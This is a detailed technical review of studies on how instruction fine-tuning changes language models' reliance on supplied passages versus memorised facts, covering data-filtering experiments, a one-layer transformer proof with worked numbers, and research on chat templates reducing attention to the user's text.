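The training data might contain the same facts that the test passages contradict. A model trained on the statement that Paris is the capital of France will remember that fact more firmly. It may then answer "Paris" even when a passage names another capital, without any change in how it uses passages on other subjects.

To check this, Goyal and colleagues made another test set, CF_Capitals, from invented histories of countries, including one in which Lyon is the capital of France. They then removed the Alpaca examples that mention a country or a capital city, about 5% of the data, and trained Llama2-7B on the rest. This filter is broad, because it also removes examples that name a country but have nothing to do with its capital. The model's context reliance on CF_Capitals still rose and then fell.

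While training on other subjects, the model had therefore become more likely to answer questions about capitals from memory. In Neeman and colleagues' experiments, a model that answered without a passage was often repeating answers from its fine-tuning data. But in this experiment, the model must have learned the capitals mainly during pretraining, and fine-tuning changed how readily it used them. If this holds for other kinds of facts, a developer can't keep a model relying on the context for a subject such as drug doses just by leaving that subject out of the fine-tuning data. The experiment covers only one kind of fact, one dataset and one model.

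### Too few examples with context

Much of Alpaca is recall-only, so a model trained on it might learn to answer from memory even when a question comes with a passage. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training Llama2-7B only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that have a context. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so recall-only examples are not necessary for the fall, although they may make it worse.

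SQuAD provided a stricter test of whether examples with context are enough to maintain context reliance, because every question in the dataset comes with a passage that contains the answer word for word. They were not enough, since Llama2-7B's context reliance on the capitals still rose and then fell during training on SQuAD.

This result also separates the new finding from those of Longpre and colleagues (2021) and Li and colleagues (2022), who showed that models learn to ignore passages that don't support the training answer. In SQuAD, annotators wrote the questions from the passages, so almost all the passages support their answers. But many are probably redundant, because they come from Wikipedia, which is usually in the pretraining data. The fall on SQuAD is what one would expect if redundant passages can weaken context reliance on their own.

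A shortage of examples that depend on their context could still contribute. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such examples are rare in all three instruction datasets it examined, and linked this to a learned bias against the user's text. The two studies are compatible, since many of the 30% of Alpaca examples that have a context may not depend on it. Training on examples with context also appears to help overall. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, found that models trained this way pay more attention to the supplied text and depend less on parametric knowledge.

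### Removing the most predictable examples

The remaining possible cause was the non-context-critical examples. Goyal and colleagues used their perplexity test to remove the most predictable quarter of the examples, first from Alpaca and then from SQuAD. The table compares these runs with the others on the two datasets, all with Llama2-7B.

| Training data | Examples removed | Fall after the initial rise |
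|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | Yes |
| Alpaca without countries and capitals | About 5% | Yes |
| Alpaca, examples with context only | About 70% | Yes |
| Alpaca, context-critical subset | 25% with the lowest perplexity without context | Hardly any |
| SQuAD | None | Yes |
| SQuAD, context-critical subset | 25% with the lowest loss without context | None |

For Alpaca, the researchers write in the text that context reliance "barely drops" and in a figure caption that it does not drop. Removing examples based on predictability nearly ended the fall, whereas removing most of Alpaca based on format did not prevent it.

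This is also the best evidence against forgetting. The model still went through instruction fine-tuning on the same kind of data but kept its reliance on context. Forgetting could explain the whole pattern only if the most predictable examples caused most of the forgetting. That would be odd, because a model makes small errors on these examples, so they should change its weights relatively little.

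Because the cutoff was fixed at a quarter, some redundant passages probably remained in the training data. If so, a model can train on some of them without relying less on context, and whether its reliance falls depends on the balance between those passages and the context-critical examples. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary the share of data removed to test this.

### How much the filter proves

The filter reduced the amount of training data as well as changing its content. Goyal and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to remove a random 25% of the data and see whether context reliance still falls. Training on only the examples with context partly makes up for this. That subset was much smaller than the full dataset and context reliance still fell, so a smaller dataset alone doesn't prevent the fall.

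The comparison is less exact because the paper doesn't specify whether the Alpaca filter was applied to the whole dataset or only to the examples with context. It describes removing 25% of Alpaca, which would leave 75% of the dataset, including many examples without context. But the name "context-critical" and the surrounding discussion suggest that the researchers may have filtered only the examples with context, which would leave about 22.5% of the dataset ($0.75 \times 0.30$). If they filtered the whole dataset, many of the removed examples may have been recall-only, and the result would be weaker evidence about redundant passages. The SQuAD experiment avoids this problem because all its examples have a passage.

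Training on the filtered Alpaca produced lower benchmark scores than training on all of it. Goyal and colleagues expected this, but perhaps context reliance falls only once a model reaches a certain level of general ability, and the filtered run did not reach that level. The examples with context are partial evidence against this explanation, since training on them also lowered benchmark scores and context reliance still fell. A direct test would compare the runs at equal benchmark scores.

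A developer who removes the predictable examples keeps more context reliance but loses some general performance. Without a comparison that removes examples at random, we can't tell whether benchmark scores fell because there was less data or because the predictable examples were useful. Those examples might, for instance, help a model retrieve what it learned in pretraining, which would help on MMLU.

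It is also unclear what the removed examples had in common. A response can be predictable without the context because the model remembers the fact or because there are few possible responses. Suppose the instruction asks whether a review is positive or negative, and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 without seeing the review. The perplexity is then only 2, compared with 20 for the question about Emmy's violin, so the filter might well remove the example even though the model can only guess without the review. If reading the review raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 nats. This reduction of 0.59 nats is about five times as large as the amount by which the passage lowers the loss in the example about Einstein.

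Examples like the review probably support context reliance, so removing them should have made the fall worse. Instead, the fall nearly disappeared, which suggests that the other removed examples had a strong effect. The test shows that predictable responses as a group cause most of the fall, but it doesn't isolate the ones that the model predicts from memory. SQuAD is again more informative, because its answers are names, dates and short phrases taken from the passage, with many possibilities for each question. If a model can easily predict such an answer without the passage, it has more likely stored the fact.

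Another useful experiment would be to remove the 25% of examples with the highest perplexity. If predictable examples cause the fall in context reliance, the fall should begin earlier or be larger than after removing the same number of examples at random. If neither happened, that would be evidence against the explanation.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a study of how to make models follow retrieved documents, says Goyal and colleagues demonstrated that fine-tuning on non-context-critical examples substantially increases a model's reliance on parametric knowledge when such examples make up a large proportion of the data. This claim goes further than the experiments. Goyal and colleagues removed predictable examples from two datasets and largely stopped the fall in context reliance, but they didn't train on such examples alone or vary their proportion. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*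 uses the finding to justify its choice of training data and doesn't replicate it.

The rise and fall has broader support than its explanation. It appeared in three model families and on three instruction datasets, while the filtering experiments used only Llama2-7B. All three models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning on example responses, whereas developers often train released models further with human preferences or rewards. The filter may be hard to use elsewhere because many instruction datasets don't store the question and its context separately. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tried adding counterfactual examples and restricting which weights training could change, with limited success.

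The filter also doesn't explain why context reliance rises before it falls, since predictable examples are in the training data from the beginning. Goyal and colleagues attribute the delayed fall to the context-critical examples, which have a higher loss at first and therefore dominate the early updates.

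## Why the fall comes late: a one-layer transformer worked through

If context-critical examples dominate the early updates, we still need to explain why the other examples dominate later. Goyal and colleagues show how this shift could happen in a transformer small enough to analyse by hand, with one layer, one attention head and an input of at most three tokens. They prove that training can first raise and then lower this model's attention to the context, and that its preference for the context's answer rises and falls with that attention.

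A proof about a one-layer transformer can show that the explanation is coherent and which conditions it depends on, but it can't establish what happened inside Llama2-7B. Some of those conditions are also hard to match with the experiments.

### Three tokens and one attention head

An input consists of a context token $c$, a subject token $s$ and a relation token $r$. For example, [Bangkok, Thailand, capital] is a question about the capital of Thailand with the answer included, and [Thailand, capital] is the same question without a context. When there is a context token, it is always the correct answer, so the model only has to copy it. Goyal and colleagues intend the notation to cover any instruction carried out on a context, but copying one token is a poor model of a task like sorting players by a table of scores.

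The model predicts the next token after $r$. Attention gives each input token a share of a total of 1, and the model collects information from the tokens in those proportions. Call the shares $a_c$, $a_s$ and $a_r$. Each input token also contributes a score to every possible answer $k$, written $v_c(k)$, $v_s(k)$ and $v_r(k)$. The total score of an answer is the attention-weighted sum

$$z_k = a_c\,v_c(k) + a_s\,v_s(k) + a_r\,v_r(k)$$

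and its probability is $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, a conversion called a *softmax*.

Fine-tuning can change two sets of weights. The *key-query matrix* $W_{KQ}$ determines the attention shares, and the *value matrix* $W_V$ determines what each token contributes to the scores. The value matrix stores the parametric knowledge. The model has memorised the capital of Thailand if the token "Thailand" alone gives "Bangkok" a high probability, far above the $1/K_A$ expected from guessing among $K_A$ possible answers.

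The model represents each token as a vector, its *embedding* $\phi$. Goyal and colleagues assume that all context tokens have part of this vector in common, and that all subject tokens do too:

$$\phi(c) = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\tilde c + \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\theta_C, \qquad \phi(s) = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\tilde s + \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\theta_S$$

Every context shares the direction $\theta_C$, while $\tilde c$ is specific to one context. Because $\theta_C$ is shared, the model can learn to attend more to contexts in general, including ones that never occurred in training. This fits the experiment on capitals, where context reliance fell even though the training data no longer mentioned capitals.

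The three kinds of training example differ in how well each token alone predicts the correct answer when fine-tuning begins.

| Kind of example | Input | Probability from the context alone | Probability from the subject alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-critical | $[c, s, r]$ | $\delta_C$, more than $3/(K_A-1)$ | The same as for every other answer |
| Non-context-critical | $[c, s, r]$ | $\delta_C$ | $\delta_M$, more than $2\delta_C$ |
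| Recall-only | $[s, r]$ | – | Close to 1 if memorised, close to 0 if new |

For non-context-critical examples, the model's memory must predict the answer more than twice as well as the context does, which is a stricter condition than being able to answer from memory. Goyal and colleagues also assume that each pair of subject and answer occurs only once in the data and that all examples of the same kind are equally easy.

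### Which way each example pushes attention

Let $y$ be the correct answer, so that the loss on an example is $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$. Suppose for simplicity that the relation token receives no attention, which leaves a share $a$ for the context and $1-a$ for the subject. Moving a little attention from the subject to the context changes the score of every answer $k$ by an amount proportional to $v_c(k) - v_s(k)$. The correct answer becomes more probable if its score rises by more than the average change across all answers, weighted by their current probabilities. The push that training gives to $a$ is therefore

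$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da} = \Big[v_c(y) - \sum_k p_k\,v_c(k)\Big] - \Big[v_s(y) - \sum_k p_k\,v_s(k)\Big]$$

The first bracket measures how strongly the context favours the correct answer over the model's current prediction, and the second measures the same for the subject. Training moves attention towards the token with the larger value. Because training adjusts the weights that produce $a$ rather than $a$ itself, the gradient is multiplied by $a(1-a)$. This factor is positive, so it changes the gradient's size but not its direction.

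In a context-critical example, the subject contributes the same score to every answer, so the second bracket is practically zero. The first is positive, so attention moves to the context. In a non-context-critical example, both brackets are positive, but the subject's is larger, so attention moves to the subject. A recall-only example has no context, so attention can only move between the subject and the relation token. If the model has memorised the fact, the subject favours the answer and the relation token doesn't, so attention again moves to the subject.

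The formula becomes simpler if the context and the subject raise only the score of the correct answer, by $u$ and $w$ respectively, and leave all other answers at 0. With $p$ for the probability of the correct answer,

$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da} = (1-p)(u-w)$$

The difference $u-w$ sets the direction of the push, and $1-p$, the model's remaining error, scales it. An example that the model already answers almost perfectly from memory therefore has little influence on attention.

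### The three propositions and the theorem

*Proposition 1* concerns a dataset with context-critical and non-context-critical examples, in which the first kind is at least as common as the second (the proof takes equal numbers). Training changes only $W_{KQ}$, and the value matrix stays frozen. Let $G_C^{(t)}$ be the push towards contexts in general after $t$ steps of training, and $G_S^{(t)}$ the push towards subjects in general:

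$$G_C^{(t)} = \theta_C^\top\big[-\nabla_{W_{KQ}} L(W^{(t)})\big]\phi(r), \qquad G_S^{(t)} = \theta_S^\top\big[-\nabla_{W_{KQ}} L(W^{(t)})\big]\phi(r)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss over the dataset. The proposition states that there is some learning rate for which

$$G_C^{(0)} > 0,\quad G_S^{(0)} < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_C^{(1)} < 0,\quad G_S^{(1)} > 0$$

The first step raises attention to contexts and lowers attention to subjects, and the second step does the reverse.

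*Proposition 2* concerns adding a recall-only example with a memorised fact to the dataset. At the start of training, this increases $G_S$ and leaves $G_C$ unchanged, although with a loss averaged over the dataset, the extra example would reduce $G_C$ very slightly. In the theory, such examples worsen the fall, but it also happens without them, as in the filtering experiments.

*Proposition 3* allows the value matrix to change. After one step, the subject token of a context-critical example predicts the answer better than before:

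$$\sigma\big(W_H^\top W_V^{(1)}\phi(s)\big)_y > \sigma\big(W_H^\top W_V^{(0)}\phi(s)\big)_y$$

The symbol $\sigma$ stands for the softmax, and $W_H$ is a frozen matrix that converts the output into scores. Training links the correct answer to everything the model attends to, including the subject. After training on the passage about Emmy, the name "Emmy" alone makes "violin" a little more probable. Goyal and colleagues say that this effectively converts context-critical examples into non-context-critical ones, which is why they later tried training only the query and key weights.

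*Theorem 1* carries the result over to knowledge conflicts. The test input might be [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital], where the model has memorised Bangkok. The theorem tracks how the model divides probability between the two answers:

$$M_C^{(t)} = \frac{p_c^{(t)}}{p_c^{(t)} + p_m^{(t)}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the context's answer and $p_m$ that of the remembered one. This is one minus the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues, calculated from probabilities on one question instead of counts over many. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, and for a context token that did not occur in fine-tuning,

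$$M_C^{(1)} > M_C^{(0)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_C^{(1)} > M_C^{(2)}$$

The proof shows that $M_C$ increases whenever attention to the context does, so it must peak when attention peaks. The theorem doesn't establish how far $M_C$ falls. It could stay above its starting value, and the context's answer could stay the more probable one throughout. In that case, a test that records only the model's top answer might show no fall.

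### A worked case with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Take two training examples, the questions about which instrument Emmy and Einstein played, and let the correct answer "violin" compete with 100 alternatives whose scores stay at 0. The context contributes $u = 6$ in both examples. The model knows nothing about Emmy, so $w = 0$ for her, but it remembers Einstein's hobby well, so $w = 10$ for him. The probability of the correct answer is

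$$p = \frac{e^{\,au + (1-a)w}}{e^{\,au + (1-a)w} + 100}$$

| Stage | Attention to context, $a$ | Emmy: $p$ | Emmy: push on $a$ | Einstein: $p$ | Einstein: push on $a$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.17 | +5.0 | 0.97 | −0.13 | +4.87 |
| Model attends to the context | 0.9 | 0.69 | +1.87 | 0.86 | −0.57 | +1.30 |
| Model has also memorised Emmy ($w = 8$) | 0.9 | 0.83 | −0.34 | 0.86 | −0.57 | −0.91 |

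At the start, Emmy's push is almost 40 times as strong as Einstein's. The model gets her question wrong, and only the context can help, whereas it already answers Einstein's correctly from memory and has little left to gain. As training on Emmy's question moves attention to the context, the gap narrows. Emmy's push weakens because the model now usually gets her question right. Einstein's grows because the model is relying less on memory, which lowers the probability of his correct answer from 0.97 to 0.86.

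The sum is still positive at $a = 0.9$, so attention would keep rising. It turns negative in the last row only because the model has memorised Emmy's instrument, so her subject token now predicts the answer better than the context does. Both examples then push attention towards the subject.

Suppose that in a knowledge conflict, the context supports one answer with strength 6 and memory supports another with strength 10. Their scores are $6a$ and $10(1-a)$, so the context wins only if $a$ exceeds 0.625. At the start, with $a = 0.5$, the remembered answer leads by 5 to 3. At $a = 0.9$, the context's answer leads by 5.4 to 1. If attention later falls to 0.6, the remembered answer leads again, by 4 to 3.6.

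In general the model answers from the context if $a > w/(u+w)$. This threshold is 0.5 for a fact remembered with strength 6 and about 0.77 for one with strength 20. As attention declines, the model should therefore return to memory first on the facts it knows best, and accuracy over a whole test set should fall gradually rather than all at once. The measured decline on the world facts was gradual, but Goyal and colleagues didn't sort the test questions by how well the model knew the answers, which would have tested whether it returns to memory first on the best-known facts.

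### How the push can change direction

In the worked case, the push needed memorisation to reverse, but in Proposition 1 it reverses with the value matrix frozen. This would be impossible if every example had the same attention share $a$ and training proceeded in very small steps. The total push would then depend only on $a$. Before $a$ could turn back, it would have to reach a value where the push is zero, and it would stop there.

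With Emmy's memory strength kept at 0 and equal numbers of Emmy and Einstein examples, the push favours the context even at $a = 1$, where the two values are +1.19 and −0.79. With three Einstein examples per Emmy example, the pushes balance at about $a = 0.91$, and attention rises to that level and stays there. The growing influence of the non-context-critical examples therefore explains why the rise slows and ends, but not why a fall follows.

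The published proof avoids this because it takes large steps and because attention can differ from token to token, since each embedding has its own part as well as a common one. If the two examples use the paper's half-shared embeddings and start again from equal attention, with memory strengths of 0 and 10, one step with a learning rate of 5 raises attention to the context to 0.998 for Emmy and 0.951 for Einstein. It rises further for Emmy because her example also acts on the part of the embeddings that only her tokens have.

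At the second step, Emmy's example has almost no attention left to move. Its push on the underlying weights is only 0.003, compared with −0.032 for Einstein's, so the common part now moves away from contexts. Attention to a context that did not occur in training rises from 0.5 to 0.954 and then falls to 0.951. The theorem requires this fall, but it is tiny. With a learning rate of 1, attention to the new context still rises at the second step, from 0.65 to 0.70.

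These strengths don't satisfy all the conditions of the proposition. The context alone would give "violin" a probability of 0.80, and memory can't give it more than twice that. The fall could be a different size where the conditions hold. But the proposition guarantees only the direction of the change, and only for some learning rate. The runs took many small steps before context reliance peaked, so the "second step" of the proof has no direct counterpart in them.

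Proofs in this field often cover only the first steps of training because later steps are much harder to analyse. According to Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), who study how one-layer transformers reason from their input, existing theory covered either the first gradient step or an infinite number of samples, while their own analysis handles a finite number. Goyal and colleagues analyse the first two steps, the minimum for showing a change of direction, but don't show where attention eventually settles.

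### Memorisation as a second route

Proposition 3 suggests another way for attention to the context to fall, shown in the last row of the worked table. As the value matrix changes, the model memorises the answers to context-critical examples, and these examples stop pushing attention towards the context. This doesn't require large steps, because the value matrix now changes during training as well as the attention. Attention to the context can therefore rise at first, then fall once the model has memorised enough answers.

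The proposition, however, shows only that the subject becomes a better predictor after one step than it was before. The push changes sign only if the subject becomes a better predictor than the context, and the worked case assumes this by raising $w$ for Emmy from 0 to 8 while keeping $u$ at 6. In the model, the update that links "Emmy" to the answer also strengthens the context token's contribution, in proportion to attention. At $a = 0.9$, the context would gain about nine times as much from that example as the subject. Memory could overtake the context only if something else limited how much the context can contribute. This is conceivable in a real language model, which has to find the answer in a long passage, but the one-layer model doesn't have to search because its context is the answer.

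The same point applies to the non-context-critical examples, which push attention towards the subject only while memory predicts the answer better than the context does. If training improved the model's reading enough to raise $u$ from 6 to 11, the Einstein example would push attention towards the context as well. Freezing the value matrix rules this out. The theory therefore relies on the assumption that reading remains weaker than memory on these examples, although much of instruction fine-tuning is supposed to improve reading.

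Timing is also a problem for both routes. Each step in the one-layer model uses the whole dataset, so the second step uses the same examples as the first. In the experiments, context reliance on the quotations peaked well before training repeated any example. Before the peak, the question about Emmy would not have come up again, so neither memorising her instrument nor learning to attend to her particular context token would have affected the updates. Real datasets repeat names and facts across examples, which the assumptions of the one-layer model exclude. This repetition could bring the effect forward, but it would have to be extensive to cause a fall this early.

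A slow change in general recall would avoid this problem. Fine-tuning may teach the model to produce stored facts more readily, including facts that aren't in the fine-tuning data. In the version with three Einstein examples for every Emmy example, raising the strength of Einstein's memory from 10 to 14 lowers the balance point from 0.91 to about 0.88. The attention that the context needs in a conflict with an equally strong memory also rises, from 0.625 to 0.70. Both changes would reduce context reliance, even if no example occurred twice. This explanation goes beyond the theorem, but it also fits the experiment on capitals.

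The derivation of the signs is more reliable than the account of the reversal because it doesn't depend on the learning rate or the number of steps. It explains why predictable examples matter so little at first and why their relative influence grows. It also applies to counterfactual training examples. For the input [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital] with "Chiang Mai" as the target, the second bracket of the gradient formula is negative and adds to the push towards the context.

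### Attention measured in Llama2-7B

Goyal and colleagues also checked whether attention to the context rises and then falls in a full-sized model. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on Alpaca and measured its attention to the context, averaged over all layers, on the questions about altered world facts. This attention first increased and then decreased, as the theory predicts. They present this as an interesting correlation and say they are not drawing conclusions about how attention behaves in deep networks.

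Their reason is that later layers no longer work on separate tokens. In the one-layer model, attention to the subject can retrieve only what the model has stored about the subject. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, and each passes information between positions. When the model reads the passage about the earthquake in Kabul and the question about the capital of Afghanistan, an early layer may copy "Herat" from the passage to the position of "Afghanistan" in the question. A later layer that attends to "Afghanistan" then retrieves the context's answer, although the measurement counts this as attention to the question. Conversely, a layer that attends to "Afghan government" in the passage may retrieve the stored fact that the capital is Kabul.

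Averaging over layers adds to the uncertainty, because the same average could result from a small change in every layer or a large change in a few, and only some layers may affect the model's answer. The fall in attention to the passage could also be an effect of the model's reliance on memory rather than its cause. An experimenter could test the direction of causation by taking a late checkpoint, restoring the attention pattern from the checkpoint with the highest context reliance, and seeing whether the model goes back to answering "Herat".

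## Chat-formatted training and attention to the user's text

Yihan Wang, Andrew Bai, Nanyun Peng and Cho-Jui Hsieh changed a model's attention directly in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (preprint November 2024, NeurIPS 2025). They tested it on finding one sentence in a long text, which is easier than handling a knowledge conflict. They had noticed that released instruct models often find the sentence less reliably than their base models do. Most of the difference disappeared when they removed the formatting that marks a prompt as a chat.

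### Chat templates

A *chat template* is the fixed layout in which a chat program passes a conversation to a model. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, so the program inserts markers to show who wrote what. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and some templates have a third for general instructions from the developer. If a user pastes in a contract and asks about a deadline, the contract and the question are both in the user's turn.

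Base models rarely encounter chat-formatting markers in pretraining, so they learn their meaning mainly from instruction fine-tuning. Wang, Bai, Peng and Hsieh suspect that this makes models prone to learning a bias tied to the markers. If the responses in the training data seldom depend on what the user supplied, a model may learn to give less weight to any text in the user's turn, including text it needs.

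### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The *needle-in-a-haystack* test hides a sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects (the haystack) and asks a question that the sentence answers. In the usual needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. In the researchers' example, the needle is inserted between two sentences of an essay about addiction. UK Government BEIS's *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)* also inserts it between sentences, but *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) puts it on its own line, where it may be easier to spot.

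Each model took 400 tests, which combined 20 text lengths with 20 positions of the needle. The shortest text had 200 tokens and the longest filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. The score is *recall*, the share of the expected keywords $K$ that appear in the output:

$$R = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{w \in K} \mathbf{1}(w \in \text{output})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the keyword appears and 0 if it doesn't. If the keywords are "sandwich", "Dolores Park" and "sunny day", an answer that leaves out the weather scores 0.67 even though the model found the needle. Part of any fall in recall could therefore come from the model paraphrasing or shortening its answers, which seems more likely in a chat than in plain text.

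In the main comparison, the researchers also began the model's answer with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". The needle starts with the same words, so the model can find them earlier in the text and copy what follows. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, criticise needle tests for allowing such literal matches. Because the task is so easy, a low score is more informative than a high one, which is only weak evidence that a model understands a long text.

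The test also contains no knowledge conflict. A model may associate San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, but it has no stored fact that the needle contradicts. Recall scores don't distinguish a failing model that wrote about the bridge from one that wrote nonsense, so they can't show whether the model fell back on memory. Relying on the context requires retrieving information from it, which recall measures, but a model could find every needle and still answer "Kabul" after reading that Afghanistan's capital had moved to Herat.

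### Eight models with and without the template

The researchers compared eight instruct models with their base models. All are open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't include closed models because the developers don't release the base versions. The table gives recall in percent, with the beginning of the answer supplied in every case.

| Model | Base | Instruct, with template | Instruct, without template |
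|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.9 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.6 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.9 | 95.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 100 | 94.1 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 100 | 84.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |

With the template, six of the eight instruct models scored lower than their base models, with losses ranging from 0.4 points in the largest Gemma model to 15 in Mistral-v0.3. The preprint calls the deterioration consistent, which overstates it, since Llama-2-7B hardly changed and Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nine points.

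Removing the template has a more uniform effect. Recall rose in all eight models, and in Mistral-v0.3 it returned almost to the base model's level. The weights are the same with and without the template, so fine-tuning left the ability to find the needle in place, and the template masks it. Only Llama-2-13B still had a sizeable gap, recovering about 60% of the recall it had lost.

*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models that learn one task after another. These models did worse on earlier tasks but recovered when given part of a correct line of reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models still had the ability but the new instructions had failed to activate it.

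Users don't normally write the beginning of the model's answer. When the researchers left it out but kept the template, Mistral-v0.3 fell further, to 72.0%, and the smallest Llama-2 model fell from 99.2% to 92.5%. The other six models changed by less than 1.5 points, and two of them rose.

Results for base models with a template would help to interpret the table, but the preprint doesn't report any. If the markers lowered recall in a base model as well, they might just interfere with copying the needle, for instance by separating the supplied beginning of the answer from the rest of the prompt. If they made no difference there, the effect would have to come from fine-tuning. The table also can't show which part of a company's training is responsible, since some of these models were trained on human preferences after instruction fine-tuning.

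The model needs the template's markers to recognise where the user's message ends and its own response should begin, so leaving out the template is not a practical remedy.

### Less attention to the user's turn

To explain the lower recall, the researchers measured attention as a model produces the first word of its answer. At that point, the model can attend to the user's turn, which contains the haystack, the needle and the question, and to the beginning of the answer, which the template assigns to the assistant. The researchers added up the attention to each part, leaving out the template's own markers. They then rescaled the remaining attention, including attention to the marker that opens every input, to a total of 1.

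With the template, every model attended less to the user's tokens and more to the assistant's. These figures exclude the markers, so the shift isn't just attention that the markers absorbed. The essay's words were also the same in both conditions, so a model evidently attends less to a text when a marker attributes it to the user.

The researchers' choice of attention head probably exaggerates the shift. Each layer of these models has many heads, which attend to different things. In one middle layer, the researchers measured the head that attended most to the user's text *without* the template. Suppose that two heads give the user's text shares of 0.8 and 0.7 without the template and 0.7 and 0.8 with it. Their combined attention hasn't changed, but the chosen head shows a fall of 0.1. Averaging over all heads, or choosing the head on separate prompts, would avoid this problem.

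All the attention measurements used texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 found every needle at that length, even though their attention to the user's text also fell noticeably. A fall in attention is therefore not enough to make a model miss the needle. It may matter only when a text is so long that the needle's share of attention is already small.

### Steering attention back

If lower attention causes the lower recall, raising it by hand should help. The researchers did this while the model was running, without any further training. Let $a(x,y)$ be the attention that token $x$ gives to token $y$, and let $U$ be the set of tokens in the user's turn. The steered attention is

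$$\hat a(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z} \times \begin{cases} a(x,y) & \text{if } y \in U \\ \alpha\, a(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and $Z$ rescales the total to 1. For example, if a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the user's tokens and 0.4 to the rest, $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the 0.4 to 0.2. After rescaling, the user's tokens receive $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

The researchers applied this to one head in each layer, again the one that attended most to the user's tokens. They tried six values of $\alpha$ for each model and kept the one with the best recall. Because steering requires custom code that runs slowly on long texts, they tested only the two Llama-2 models. They also used two question-answering datasets. QuAC requires the model to answer open-ended questions from a passage, and DROP requires it to add, sort or count facts from a passage. All figures are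 percentages.

| Test | Llama-2-7B-Chat | With steering | Llama-2-13B-Chat | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle recall | 99.17 | 99.35 | 92.07 | 93.75 |
| QuAC | 13.3 | 13.4 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| DROP | 44.22 | 44.16 | 46.20 | 45.84 |

In these runs, the larger model's recall without the template was 95.78%, so steering recovered about 45% of the recall lost with the template. The gain of 1.7 points is small and somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ on the test itself. Both models did slightly worse on DROP. Wang, Bai, Peng and Hsieh take this as a sign that forcing attention towards the user's text can impair other abilities, such as arithmetic, although the smaller model's decline of 0.06 points could easily be chance.

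Steering shows that attention influences recall, not just that the two are correlated. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the balance of attention between user and assistant. The factor $\alpha$ also reduces attention to the template's markers, which the earlier measurement left out, so the model may have improved because it attended less to them. Steering the same models without the template would be another useful control. If recall rose there too, steering would be a general aid to retrieval, and the improvement would be weak evidence of a bias that the template brings out.

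### Scoring how much a response depends on the user's text

The researchers suspected that models learn the bias from training examples whose responses depend little on the user's text. To find the examples that do depend on it, they ran the training data through a model that had already gone through instruction fine-tuning and recorded its attention. The *context-dependency score* of a response $Y$ is

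$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\,\max_{h}\,\sum_{x \in X} a_h(y,x)$$

where $X$ contains everything the user has written up to that point in the conversation, and $a_h(y,x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the user's token $x$ at response token $y$. For each response token, the formula adds up the attention to the user's text in every head and takes the highest total. It then averages these totals over the response.

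Suppose a response has three tokens, and the highest totals are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. The score is

$$\frac{0.8+0.5+0.7}{3} \approx 0.67$$

The researchers set the threshold at 0.6, so this example counts as context-dependent. They used a single middle layer to save computation. A check on 500 conversations suggests this was harmless, since nine middle layers gave largely the same examples.

Their scoring model was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. It classified 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT as context-dependent, 18% in UltraChat and fewer than a quarter in WizardLM, a dataset of instructions that a language model rewrote to make them more complex. The 10% of ShareGPT is still about 33,000 instructions.

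The score measures how much the model attended to the user's text, whereas the perplexity filter of Goyal and colleagues measures how well a model predicts a response without its context. A model may attend to the text even when it could have answered without it. When a prompt includes the passage about Einstein's violin, a model might well attend to the word "violin" in the passage before writing it. The example would then score highly, although its passage is redundant.

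A response can also score low even though it depends on the user's request. A poem about the sea depends on the request for it, but most of its words depend more on the lines before them. The first word of a response can depend only on the user's text and the markers, while the five-hundredth can also depend on the 499 words before it. Long responses therefore probably score lower than short ones, whatever they depend on. The score correlates with the length of the instruction, although the researchers found many short instructions above the threshold.

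### The indicator token

Goyal and colleagues removed examples from the training data, while Wang, Bai, Peng and Hsieh kept them all and labelled the context-dependent ones. They added an *indicator token* to the model's vocabulary and appended it to every instruction whose response scored above 0.6. During fine-tuning, the model can learn that responses to instructions with this token draw heavily on the user's text. Users can then append the token to their own instructions to request such a response.

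They fine-tuned three base models on three datasets, with and without the indicator. In each cell of the table, the first number comes from ordinary fine-tuning and the second from fine-tuning and testing with the indicator. Needle recall, SQuAD and DROP scores are percentages. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness, with GPT-4 rating responses from 1 to 10.

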